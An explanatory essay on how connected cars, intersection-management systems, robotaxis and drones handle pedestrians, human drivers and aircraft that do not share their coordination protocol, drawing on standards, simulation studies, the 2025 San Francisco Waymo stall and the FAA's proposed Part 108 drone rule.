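# How AI agents should treat people, animals and systems that do not share their protocol

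## What it means to be outside a shared protocol

AI agents that operate near one another, such as self-driving cars, drones and software assistants, can coordinate through a shared protocol, which is an agreed set of messages and rules for announcing intentions, making requests and settling who goes first. An agent that sends and obeys those messages is a compliant peer. Any party that does not take part, whether unable, unequipped or unwilling, is an outsider. Deer, toddlers, cyclists without radios, twenty-year-old cars and old booking systems are all outsiders. How agents should treat them is partly an engineering question and partly a question of who must lose time, buy a device or run a risk.

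Suppose two connected cars meet on a residential street where parked vehicles leave room for only one to pass, and local rules give precedence to the car coming from the north. The southern car broadcasts the path it plans to drive, which stops short of the gap, and a second path it would drive if the other car held back. The northern car calculates that it would lose little by holding back, so it slows and broadcasts a changed path. The southern car treats the change as agreement and moves into the gap. Then a child runs out from between the parked vehicles. She has not broadcast a path, and the cars' exchange did not account for her.

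The negotiation in this scene follows *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), a study by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, of how cars might agree on manoeuvres. The child also has a real counterpart. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor.

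### How a protocol settles who goes first

*Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of coordination, "managing dependencies between activities", and divides it into deciding whom to coordinate with and deciding how. A protocol covers how to coordinate and takes the list of partners as given. The child and the approaching car depend closely on each other, since both are about to occupy the same few metres of road, but she is not on any agent's list of partners.

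A protocol has to handle identity, intention, request and commitment in some form for the parties on the list. Road traffic uses V2X (vehicle-to-everything), which is radio messaging between vehicles and other vehicles, roadside equipment or people carrying devices. *Safer Mobility Through V2X Communication* (Kenney, 2026) describes the basic American message, which carries a car's position, speed, heading, acceleration, braking and size. The sender signs it under a temporary pseudonym, so a receiver can check that an authorised device sent it without learning whose car it was. Standards specify what a car transmits but generally not how the receiving car responds.

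A position report is only the lowest level of cooperation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), from the engineering standards body SAE, distinguishes sharing state, sharing intent and seeking agreement on a plan. In an EU-funded glossary, FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) describes sharing state as "Here I am, and here is what I see", and its *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) describes seeking agreement as "Let's do this together". FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* covers orders, which a transport authority might send and which depend on a prior understanding that the recipient will obey.

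The two cars on the narrow street were seeking agreement. In ETSI's scheme, traffic law decides which vehicle has precedence, and the vehicle with lower precedence must change its path to remove a conflict. It may also send a requested path, as the southern car did. In the basic version, the other vehicle sends no explicit answer and grants the request by changing the path it broadcasts. An extended version adds explicit acceptance and refusal, and attaches a "cooperation cost" between −1 and 1 to every path. A cost of −1 marks the best path a vehicle could have if all the other equipped vehicles made way for it, and +1 marks the greatest inconvenience it would accept for another vehicle. Manufacturers will calculate these numbers differently, so ETSI expects them to show only a trend. If a conflict persists, every vehicle switches to a fallback, typically slowing down.

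The child has no number of her own in this bargaining, so a delay or danger to her counts only if a manufacturer has included it in its own car's costs.

Protocols for software agents have the same general shape. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a protocol meant to let agents discover each other's capabilities, negotiate the form of an interaction and manage shared tasks. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the current version, which more than 150 organisations support. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that states who the agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a request, which usually opens a Task that moves through named states such as submitted, working, input required, rejected and completed. The requesting agent can see the card and the states, but not the other agent's model, memory or plans.

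A shared protocol does not guarantee that two agents understand each other, even when both comply with it. Older agent languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL had formal ways to exchange commitments, beliefs and intentions, but they proved too rigid for wide use. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most handle the delivery and format of messages well but offer little for checking that both sides mean the same thing. In their example, two agents asked to book a flight to Springfield can exchange valid messages and still buy a ticket to the wrong state.

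### Who the outsiders are

Some outsiders cannot signal at all. An agent can learn something from how animals and small children move, but they do not send messages to cars, and manufacturers cannot count on teaching them to.

Others signal well but use a different convention. A driver waves another car through, a cyclist sticks out an arm, and a pedestrian looks at the driver before stepping off the kerb. ETSI lists such hand signals and looks, along with turn signals, as ways road users already share intent. But the receiver may misread them. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flashed headlight can mean either an offer to yield or an assertion of priority, depending on the local driving culture.

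Old computer systems can also fall outside a shared protocol, and software can become old quickly. A program written for A2A version 0.3 gets an error if it contacts an agent that offers only version 1.0, according to Ghumare's guide. The program was compliant a few months earlier, and its code has not changed. The newer agent's operator can fix this by advertising a 0.3 interface alongside the new one. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) expects the same problem with machinery, because AI models and their interfaces change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices can stay in service for decades.

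Some parties could join a protocol but choose not to, such as a driver who disables a transmitter or a haulage firm that does not want to broadcast where its lorries are. They are easy to overcount. An American whose car has no V2X radio, for example, has probably never had the chance to buy one. Kenney put the number of V2X-equipped vehicles in May 2026 at more than 2.5 million in Europe, more than 700,000 in Japan, about 100,000 in China and very few in the United States. American regulators had let a proposed mandate lapse in 2017 and reassigned most of the radio band to Wi-Fi in 2020.

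"Uncooperative" implies that someone turned down an offer, so it is a fair word for the driver who disables the transmitter. It doesn't fit the child, who was never made an offer, or the waving driver, who made one that the car's software missed. (Aviation uses "non-cooperative" for aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically, but the technical term implies no hostility.) ETSI remarks that participants who do not communicate "may disturb a collective action". This is accurate for the cars that are negotiating, but a pedestrian waiting to cross could equally say that the cars' arrangement disturbs the crossing.

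The label matters in practice because pressure works only on a party that can respond to it. A reservation system, in which connected cars book a path through a junction, could persuade some owners to fit radios by giving equipped cars shorter waits. Longer waits would not persuade a deer or a four-year-old to do anything, and imposing them on twenty-year-old cars would probably mostly penalize people who cannot afford a newer car.

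### Four policies toward outsiders

A designer has roughly four policies to choose from and can combine them. The choice may well differ between a dog and a lorry.

| Policy | What it demands of the agent | What it demands of the outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the outsider as a moving obstacle | Detect it, project its path from position and speed, keep clear | Nothing deliberate, but sudden changes of course are dangerous |
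| Infer its intentions from observed behaviour | Read motion, posture, gaze and informal signals, and allow for being wrong | Behaviour that resembles what the agent has learned to read |
| Give it priority by default | Detect it in time to yield, and accept the delay | Nothing |
| Require it to carry equipment | Receive the signal and act on it | Buy, carry and charge a device that works |

Treating everything as a moving obstacle covers anything the sensors can pick up, including things no engineer thought of, but it is crude because it ignores how others react to the car. A child, for example, may see the car and freeze or turn back. ETSI considers pedestrians and cyclists harder to predict than vehicles because they have little inertia and the layout of the road constrains them less. Road users who are uncertain about each other drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps, which delays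 passengers and the traffic behind. If the designer trims those margins to save time, the outsider faces more risk.

Inferring intentions can recover some of that lost time. A driver who slows slightly is often going to yield, and an agent that detects this need not wait for a full stop. Pedestrians' intentions are harder to infer. Hu and colleagues conclude from two datasets of pedestrian behaviour that predicting a crossing requires motion history, visual context and appearance together. Although inference seems to require nothing of people outside the protocol, it favours those who behave in the usual way. The European Cyclists' Federation, in its position piece *Automated vehicles, connected transport technologies and cycling*, objects to any device that relies on cyclists being in a prescribed place on the road. Cyclists leave the bike lane when someone has parked in it, and many streets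 have no bike lane.

Giving outsiders priority by default depends on detecting them. A car cannot yield to a child its sensors have not picked up, so beside a row of parked vehicles it has to drive slowly enough to stop for someone who might be there. The moral case for this policy is that whoever can do the damage should give way. ECF puts pedestrians at the top of its order of priority, followed by cyclists, and wants the motor vehicle held at fault unless its side can prove otherwise. But yielding is sometimes the wrong choice. If the outsider is a driver waving a robotaxi through, and the robotaxi always gives way, neither vehicle moves.

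Requiring equipment is the most debated approach. The strongest example in its favor is the child behind the SUV, because a radio signal can reach a car whose camera's view is blocked. Kenney cites figures showing that serious scooter injuries in the United States rose from 69,329 in 2023 to 118,485 in 2024, and thinks V2X could almost certainly help. A device for a scooter or a pedestrian could be simple because it would only need to broadcast. SAE's taxonomy already counts pedestrians and cyclists as participants in cooperative driving if they carry compatible devices.

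Cycling and road-safety groups have for years opposed any duty to carry a sensor. Streetsblog USA's *Wear a sensor everywhere just to stay alive* (2018) expresses alarm that a figure in the bicycle industry said he could imagine mandatory sensors for cyclists. It cites American city transport officials, who held that safe operation without external sensors should be non-negotiable. ETA's *Driving towards dystopia* (2025) calls the idea "beaconisation" and attacks it for placing the burden on those most at risk when the British Highway Code now sets out a hierarchy of responsibility. ECF asks whether children walking to school should carry devices too, and whether a court would hold an injured cyclist liable for not having one.

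ECF argued that the technology to bring bicycles into a safety-critical network did not exist. That part of its case is now dated, because suppliers are working on cheap devices. Its argument about who ends up bearing the risk is less dated. Once most cyclists broadcast, engineers and drivers have some reason to assume that a road with no signals is empty. The danger then shifts to those who still don't broadcast, who will tend to be the youngest and the poorest, along with anyone whose battery is flat.

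The engineering documents do not support making a car depend on the signal. SAE states that nothing in its taxonomy should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe, and FAME's definition of agreement-seeking requires every party to operate competently whatever the others do. On this view, a broadcast is an extra source of warning that can be welcomed without requiring anyone to carry a transmitter.

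Outsiders can also get part of the benefit without doing anything themselves. Roadside cameras or laser scanners detect a pedestrian, and a roadside unit sends the warning, acting as what Kenney calls a proxy. Japan already uses this approach. The road authority pays for the equipment, and pedestrians are protected only where it has been installed. Europe had about 10,000 roadside units of all kinds in 2026, so most streets there had none.

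### Open-set coordination

Researchers on cooperative driving have mostly left these choices aside. Hu and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications on vehicles that share perception, infer intent and plan together, and concluded that most studies assume a closed cooperative set, in which all agents share protocols, objectives and communication interfaces. They write that "public roads violate this assumption", because a car in service has to deal with older vehicles, aggressive drivers, pedestrians, cyclists, construction workers and non-standard robots. They call this problem open-set coordination. The agent must work out what an unknown party can do, what it intends and how it is likely to respond, using only observation and motion. Because this is a narrative review, "most" reflects the reviewers' informed judgment of the field rather than a count.

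The finding concerns research on cars that cooperate, and does not mean that driverless cars in general have ignored pedestrians. Hu and colleagues note that the field historically aimed at self-contained vehicles that rely on no other road user, and to which practically everyone is therefore an outsider. The finding does undercut any promise about mixed streets that rests on closed-set results. If a study in which every car negotiates shows that negotiating cars clear a junction faster, the result is little evidence about the same junction with a school beside it.

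For the open set, Hu and colleagues favour predicting what road users will do and planning cautiously around those predictions. Generative models could predict several plausible things an unfamiliar road user might do, and the planner would choose an action that is safe in every case. Language and vision models might help interpret a hesitant driver or a distracted pedestrian, but nobody had yet demonstrated a complete driving system that combines scene understanding, social reasoning and path planning in real time. They expect quicker progress from hybrid systems that use learned prediction within fixed safety rules and always have a fallback manoeuvre.

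Most of the evidence still comes from simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests, and simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones, who react in subtle and sometimes inconsistent ways. An agent on the street may also get only a few observations before it has to act. Research on ad hoc teamwork deals with a similar lack of information, because agents work with partners they have never met and have no prior agreement with. For driving, Hu and colleagues set the target of categorising behaviour fast enough to act safely even while the car's software is still unsure what kind of road user it has detected.

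## Automated intersections and human-driven cars

At a road junction, we can measure how much an outsider disrupts a protocol, because cars there compete for patches of tarmac for fractions of a second. In *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004), the computer scientists Dresner and Stone proposed that self-driving cars could reserve those patches by radio instead of stopping at lights. Their starting point was that ordinary signals hold a car at red even when nobody is crossing. If a light is green for a fraction α of a cycle lasting P seconds, a lone car loses on average at least ½(1 − α)²P seconds. For a thirty-second cycle split evenly between two roads, that is 3.75 seconds.

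### Reserving a path

In the scheme, now called autonomous intersection management (AIM), an approaching car sends a request to a program called the intersection manager. The request gives the car's arrival time, speed, direction, size, and maximum acceleration and braking. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's journey in small time steps to find which tiles it would cover at each step, with a margin for error. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same time, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation. If its request is rejected, the car slows down and sends another. No car may enter without a reservation.

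*Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey, lists three alternatives to tiles. The simplest allows only one car in the whole junction at a time.

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) defines the full set of messages. Because messages can be lost, a car that receives no reply acts as if it has no reservation, so a radio failure should cause delays but never a collision.

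When every car was automated, simulated delays were much shorter than with traffic lights. In the 2004 tests, which had light traffic and no turns, the average delay at a junction with one lane each way was 0.016 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds under a traffic light with a twenty-second cycle. The 2008 version allowed turns, and its average delay reached only about 0.35 seconds in heavier traffic.

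These results depend on cars relying more on the manager than on their own sensors. An approaching car ignores other vehicles it detects inside the junction, because a well-timed near miss looks just like an imminent crash. Dresner and Stone simulated a car stopping suddenly in a junction with six lanes in each direction. With no emergency measures, more than 70 cars crashed. An emergency broadcast could reduce the typical number to one or two, but they assumed that the crashed car would report the collision immediately. A child or a dog in the junction cannot send such a report, so a real junction would need cameras or radar to detect them.

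### Adding human drivers

Human drivers cannot send the request or follow the timetable. In 2004 Dresner and Stone thought that the manager could leave extra room for a few human drivers, but that a traffic light would probably work better if they made up a large share of traffic. *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) combined traffic lights with the reservation system. A green light means that any car in that lane may go. While the light is green or yellow, the manager blocks all other cars from every tile that a car from that lane could use. An automated car facing a red light can still cross if it can reserve a path through the remaining tiles.

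In this version, the manager does not detect human drivers. It acts as if there were "a human-driven vehicle anywhere one could be" (Dresner and Stone, 2008), which is safe but inefficient.

A small example shows how much this limits other traffic. Two roads cross, each with one lane in each direction and traffic driving on the right, and the junction is divided into four tiles. A northbound car enters at the south-east tile. It needs only that tile to turn right, that tile and the north-east one to go straight, and those two plus the north-west tile to turn left. Cars from the other three directions can each turn left, turn right or go straight, which makes nine possible movements. The last column counts how many of the nine, taken one at a time, avoid the northbound car's tiles.

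| Northbound car | Tiles blocked | Other movements still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connected, turning right | 1 | 6 of 9 |
| Connected, going straight | 2 | 3 of 9 |
| Connected, turning left | 3 | 1 of 9 |
| Human-driven, turn unknown | 3 | 1 of 9 |

The missing information makes no difference if the human driver is turning left, but if the driver is turning right, the manager has ruled out five movements unnecessarily. Suppose 60% of drivers go straight and 20% turn each way. If the manager had information on where every car was going, it would block two tiles on average instead of three, and leave an average of 3.2 movements possible instead of one.

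The gap is larger when time is counted as well as space. If a car takes one time step to cross a tile, a connected car going straight uses the south-east tile for one step and the north-east tile for the next, or two tile-steps. Because a human driver's arrival time is unknown, the manager blocks three tiles for the whole green and yellow phase. If that phase lasts ten steps, it uses thirty of the forty available tile-steps, fifteen times as many as the connected car. Several human drivers can share one green phase, though, so the number of tile-steps per driver is highest when only one human-driven car arrives.

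Dresner and Stone simulated two patterns of lights at a junction with three lanes in each direction. The first gave all lanes from one direction a green light together, as many real signals do. When people drove half the cars, they waited slightly longer than the automated cars, but no longer than they would have at ordinary lights. The automated cars gained little, because those facing a red light could only turn right.

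The second pattern gave a green light to one lane at a time, which left most of the grid free for reservations. Dresner and Stone proposed it for traffic in which fewer than 10% of drivers are human. Average delays fell sharply, but a human driver had to wait through the green phases of all the other lanes. When 5% of drivers were human, those drivers waited far longer than average. Compared with an ordinary signal, they waited longer in light traffic and were better off only in heavy traffic.

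Dresner and Stone defended this by arguing that the benefit to the other 95% or 99% of vehicles far outweighs the harm to the human-driven ones. That is probably right for total waiting time. But they pictured the remaining human drivers as people who enjoy driving, perhaps in a classic car, rather than people who cannot afford a newer car.

This design gives pedestrians and cyclists a push-button crossing and enough time to use it. Dresner and Stone thought that adding them "follows naturally", but their mixed-traffic experiments simulated drivers and no pedestrians or cyclists. In the four-tile example, someone walking across the northern road blocks every car entering from or leaving to the north until they finish crossing. Those cars account for six of the junction's twelve possible movements. The manager has no information about anyone who crosses without pressing the button.

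### Buying a radio or being detected

The manager can recover some of the lost tiles either by getting more information from the driver or by gathering more itself.

Au, Zhang and Stone (2015), in *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, took the first route by giving the human driver a radio and a button. The driver presses the button to request a crossing, waits for an indicator to confirm it, and presses again to hand the car partial control. Because a person cannot promise an exact path, the request describes a range of possible paths, and the manager reserves every tile those paths cover. A car with only a radio must reserve a whole row across the junction. A car with cruise control can hold a constant speed, so it needs less. In the four-tile example, a driver who declares a straight path but can only give a window of three time steps would use six tile-steps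 instead of thirty.

In simulation, with 360 vehicles per hour in each lane, replacing all human-driven cars with semi-autonomous ones reduced the average delay from 39.9 to 22.4 seconds. Full automation brought it close to zero, but most of the further reduction came only after more than 90% of cars were fully automated. Below a 40% share, semi-autonomous cars did about as well as fully automated ones, partly because an automated car stuck behind a human driver at a red light cannot use the gaps it might otherwise reserve. The simulated drivers controlled their cars quite well, so real drivers might need more room than they did.

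*A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (Sharon and Stone, 2017) puts the equipment in the road instead of requiring human drivers to buy a radio. The hybrid version counts the vehicles approaching in each lane and compares the total with the number of reservation requests. If there are more vehicles than requests, the intersection manager assumes that a human driver is present and keeps that lane's possible paths clear. Otherwise, it can release those paths to other vehicles even though the lane's light is green. If an automated car's request is lost, the manager treats the car as human-driven, which wastes time but is safe. In the four-tile example, a human-driven car that the sensor detects for four of the ten steps would block twelve tile-steps instead of thirty.

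The original scheme offered little or no benefit when fewer than 90% of cars were automated. The hybrid version reduced delays for automated cars even when they made up just 1% of traffic. Human drivers did not have to buy anything, but they could no longer change lanes near the junction, because a late change would invalidate the manager's count.

Sharon and Stone also wanted to give automated cars an advantage, to encourage people to switch. They suggested that, while no more than 10% of cars are automated, a city with this aim should restrict human drivers' turns as much as possible and let automated cars turn from more lanes. By their own figures, this would reduce the number of vehicles getting through. The table gives the number of vehicles that crossed a four-way junction per hour when traffic was set at 600 vehicles per hour per lane. "Strict" means that each of the three lanes on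 an approach allows one movement, and "flexible" adds two more options across the three lanes.

| Share of automated cars | Strict for everyone | Flexible for everyone | Strict for humans, freest for automated cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (signals only) | 4,989 | 6,242 | 4,983 |
| 1% | 5,013 | 6,239 | 4,993 |
| 10% | 5,065 | 6,309 | 5,075 |
| 50% | 5,367 | 6,514 | 5,804 |

With no automated cars, flexible turning let through about 25% more vehicles than strict turning. Under the strict rules, making half of all cars automated added less than 8%. If 10% of cars were automated, a city that chose the rules favouring them would get about 1,230 fewer vehicles through every hour than one with flexible rules for everyone. Most of the people held up would be human drivers, delayed largely to make automated cars look attractive by comparison.

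Later work undercut the advice on efficiency grounds too. Many of the schemes that followed AIM ignored human drivers or tested them only in simplistic simulations, according to Parks-Young and Sharon's *Technical Report* (2022). *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022) used a more realistic test, modelling three real junctions in Utah with recorded traffic. It also compared the hybrid version with modern signals, which lengthen a green light when sensors detect more cars coming. The 2017 version assumes fixed timings and did worse than those signals until most cars were automated. A revised version that works alongside modern signals never increased total delay, but its reductions became statistically significant only when more than 15% of cars were automated.

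Giving automated cars more turning options than human drivers often increased delays. Parks-Young and Sharon describe how this can cause a deadlock. Two automated cars face each other, both waiting to turn left from lanes in which human drivers may only go straight. Each has a human-driven car behind it. The intersection manager can detect that there is a human driver in each lane but not which car it is, so it keeps both straight paths clear. This blocks both left turns, and nobody moves until the lights change. The human drivers can't use the clear paths because the automated cars are in front of them. The simplest fix was to give everyone the same turning rules.

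All of this evidence comes from simulations, in which human drivers obey the traffic lights. Every version that allows human drivers also needs working lights.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut left about a third of San Francisco without electricity and darkened traffic signals across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were affected at one point and described robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's cars follow the same signals as human drivers rather than reserving tiles, so the failure removed a convention they shared.

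Waymo had programmed its cars to use the fallback for a dark signal, which is to treat it as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that a car at a dark signal would sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and some waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

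Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It did not say how many cars stalled or for how long, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from that figure. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed, which could have contributed to the stalls by cutting cars off from remote staff.

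Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Sharing an owner and software did not give the cars a protocol for getting out of each other's way.

By Waymo's account, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home. Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported that Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it was suspending its service and said on Sunday afternoon that its cars were back on the roads. In between, the company had the cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves to keep the streets clear for emergency vehicles.

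The episode exposes a weakness in the principle that a communication failure should cause nothing worse than delay. Waiting for permission is the safe choice for one car at one junction. But when many cars wait at once, they also delay buses, other drivers and possibly ambulances, which had no part in the exchange between the cars and Waymo's staff. Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake or a fire, when delays could be fatal.

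Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate further with the mayor's office, and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 of them had already taken. The software change should reduce the number of requests, which would help whether the bottleneck was the staff or the phone network. But cars will cross with fewer checks at junctions where pedestrians have lost their signals too. Waymo's account includes no test results for the update, so it is hard to tell how much of the saved time comes from better information and how much from accepting more risk.

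## Drones and aircraft that do not broadcast their position

Sharon and Stone favored connected cars over human drivers in a simulation. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a similar policy for real aircraft. Its draft rule, Part 108, covers drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Existing rules require small drones to give way to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, a pilot flying low would often have to give way to the drone, unless the pilot's aircraft broadcasts its position.

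A pilot without a transmitter would become responsible for preventing a collision, possibly with a drone too small to see, whereas a driver without a radio at one of the simulated junctions lost time.

### How a drone detects other aircraft

The main broadcast system is ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B Out finds its position by GPS and transmits it at least once a second, along with its altitude and velocity. Any aircraft or ground station with a receiver, called ADS-B In, can pick up the signal.

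By December 2025, the FAA had granted more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and most relied on ADS-B In to avoid other aircraft, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Transforming Aviation* (2026). One drone company told GAO that its drones could detect a broadcasting aircraft a few miles away.

Many aircraft do not broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, which the FAA generally requires only in certain controlled airspace. Some crop sprayers and helicopters never enter that airspace. The FAA also exempts aircraft designed without an electrical system, such as gliders and balloons, and can let police and defence aircraft switch off their transmitters on sensitive missions. A drone needs some other sensor to find these non-cooperative aircraft.

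| Method | What it can detect | Limits reported to GAO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADS-B In | Aircraft that broadcast, often miles away | Misses silent aircraft; hills block the signal; crowded frequencies |
| Camera | Aircraft in any direction, broadcasting or not | Confuses aircraft with birds; clouds interfere; works less well at night than radar |
| Microphones | Engine and propeller noise, which software compares with known aircraft | Wind and road noise interfere; works best in quiet, remote places |
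| Ground radar | Aircraft by day or night, broadcasting or not | Short range; hard to move, so the drone must stay in one area |

GAO took these limits mostly from interviews with selected companies, associations and researchers, and did not measure how often each sensor misses an aircraft. Private pilots' groups told GAO that the safest choice was ADS-B In plus one of the other sensors. FAA officials also saw an advantage in combining them, because the second sensor still works if a transmitter fails or someone jams GPS. The FAA has approved one company's combination of ADS-B In with microphones and another's with ground radar. But drone companies said that extra sensors add weight, and that a heavier drone does more damage if it hits something.

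Drones are not normally allowed to use ADS-B Out because the FAA is concerned that they would fill the frequencies that crewed aircraft and ground stations depend on. The FAA forecast that the commercial drone fleet would pass one million by the end of 2025. By comparison, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) counts just over 200,000 registered private and business aircraft.

Drones carry Remote ID, a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signal that helps police find the operator. A researcher told GAO that one approved Remote ID beacon could reach far enough for a pilot to avoid the drone, while another reached only a fraction of that distance. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarised the complaint from pilots' groups as a "one-way visibility gap", in which a drone may detect some crewed aircraft but their pilots cannot detect the drone.

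### What Part 108 would change

FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment, describes the drones' priority as "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft". The drone would have to yield only if the crewed aircraft is:

- broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device;
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports;
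- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- flying over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of five classes.

Drones would also need equipment that detects aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives the drones' limits as 1,320 pounds and 87 knots, with flights generally below 400 feet.

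Another provision would give drones priority over all other aircraft, even those that broadcast their position, in "shielded areas". These include the space within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. The priority is described in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-spraying businesses. AOPA noted that the FAA states this priority in its explanation of the rule, but not explicitly in the two sections that deal with it.

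The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost and burden. It planned instead to set requirements for a cheap portable device that works in aircraft without electrical systems. Pilots could buy one to keep their priority over drones, or go without and yield to them.

The proposal is less burdensome than a mandate only if pilots can fly safely without the device. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), which represents many amateur builders and recreational pilots, doubts that they can. General Aviation News (2025) reported EAA's view that a transmitter would become a "safety imperative" for many low-flying pilots. If EAA is right, the proposal imposes much of the cost that the FAA wanted to avoid, even though it doesn't require anyone to buy a transmitter.

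In 2022, an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without transmitters yield to drones. FAA officials told GAO that the committee had not accounted for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and defence aircraft with their transmitters switched off, and that these aircraft might have trouble giving way. Part 108 adopts the committee's basic idea and adds exceptions for some places, but everywhere else it still requires these aircraft to yield.

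### A crop sprayer at 300 feet

Suppose a crop-spraying plane without ADS-B is crossing open country at 300 feet on its way to a field. It is outside Class B and C airspace, far from any airport or power line, and few people live below. A delivery drone is flying towards it at the same height and has only ADS-B In.

| Rule | Who must yield | Can the drone detect the plane? | Can the pilot see the drone? |
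| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing rule | Drone | No, unless its operator adds another sensor | Probably not in time |
| Part 108 as proposed | Pilot | No, and the rule does not require another sensor here | Probably not in time |
| Transmitters on all crewed aircraft, drones yield | Drone | Yes, if the transmitter and receiver both work | Probably not in time, but the drone can move first |

The existing rule does not make this encounter safe, because it requires the drone to give way and this drone cannot detect the plane. But the operator had to explain to the FAA how it would avoid other aircraft before getting a waiver, so someone on the drone's side is responsible for that limitation. The plane's pilot must also watch for other traffic, regardless of who has the right of way.

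Part 108 would shift the duty to yield from the drone to the pilot without helping either detect the other. The drone also couldn't tell when it was using its priority. Its receiver would pick up nothing whether a plane that isn't broadcasting was nearby or the sky was empty, so it would continue on its route in both cases.

A transmitter on the plane gives the drone time to avoid it. If the plane flies at 140 mph and the drone at 100 mph, the drone's maximum under the proposal, they approach each other head-on at 352 feet per second. If the drone picks up the signal three miles away, it has 45 seconds to descend or turn.

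To get even ten seconds' warning by eye, the pilot would have to spot the drone from 3,520 feet. At that distance, a drone three feet across looks about as big as an American quarter seen from 90 feet. It would also stay at almost the same point in the windscreen, as objects on a collision course do, so the pilot would have little movement to notice.

AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modelled whether pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports would see small drones. The chance was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those many hobbyists fly. These figures come from a model, and they are for flights near airports rather than over farmland. Part 108 drones would also carry anti-collision lights, and a pilot might well see the largest, which would weigh about as much as a small two-seat aeroplane. For small drones, though, a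 duty to yield that depends on eyesight would fail most of the time.

A pilot is less likely to see a drone once spraying begins. In AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*, NAAA's chief executive, Andrew Moore, says it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to see a drone while spraying 10 feet above the ground at up to 140 mph. He has an interest in the outcome, but the study is consistent with his claim.

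A pilot could in principle avoid drones by staying out of the areas where they fly. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* states that operators would need approval for the area they intend to use, so the FAA could publish those areas. That might help someone on a pleasure flight, but a pilot hired to spray a field in one of those areas would still have to fly there.

Pilots would also need to know which rule applied where they were. AOPA asked how pilots would find the boundaries between population categories, which follow no easily visible line on the ground. A pilot could cross a boundary and gain or lose priority without noticing.

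### Who should carry the equipment

The drone operators have a good argument that it is more efficient for crewed aircraft to broadcast their position than for drones to detect silent ones. Drones required to yield to silent aircraft must first detect them, and the available sensors are heavy, unreliable or tied to one place. One transmitter on a crewed aircraft makes it detectable to every suitably equipped drone nearby. *Portable Electronic Conspicuity (EC) is Drone Repellent*, from the manufacturer uAvionix, puts the typical price of a battery-powered device at under $1,000.

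The strength of this argument depends on how many drones share the cost. As a rough estimate, buying a $1,000 device for each of 200,000 aircraft would cost $200 million, or less in practice because many already have ADS-B Out. Spread over a million commercial drones, that is $200 each, probably much less than a second sensor would cost. If only 100,000 drones ever fly under Part 108, it is $2,000 each, which is much closer to the cost of a second sensor.

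Who should pay for the equipment is a separate question from where it is cheapest to install. Drone companies or the government could buy transmitters for pilots. AOPA asked the FAA to consider a subsidy like the rebate the agency offered before an earlier ADS-B requirement took effect in 2020. EAA complained that pilots would otherwise "partially underwrite" a profitable drone business.

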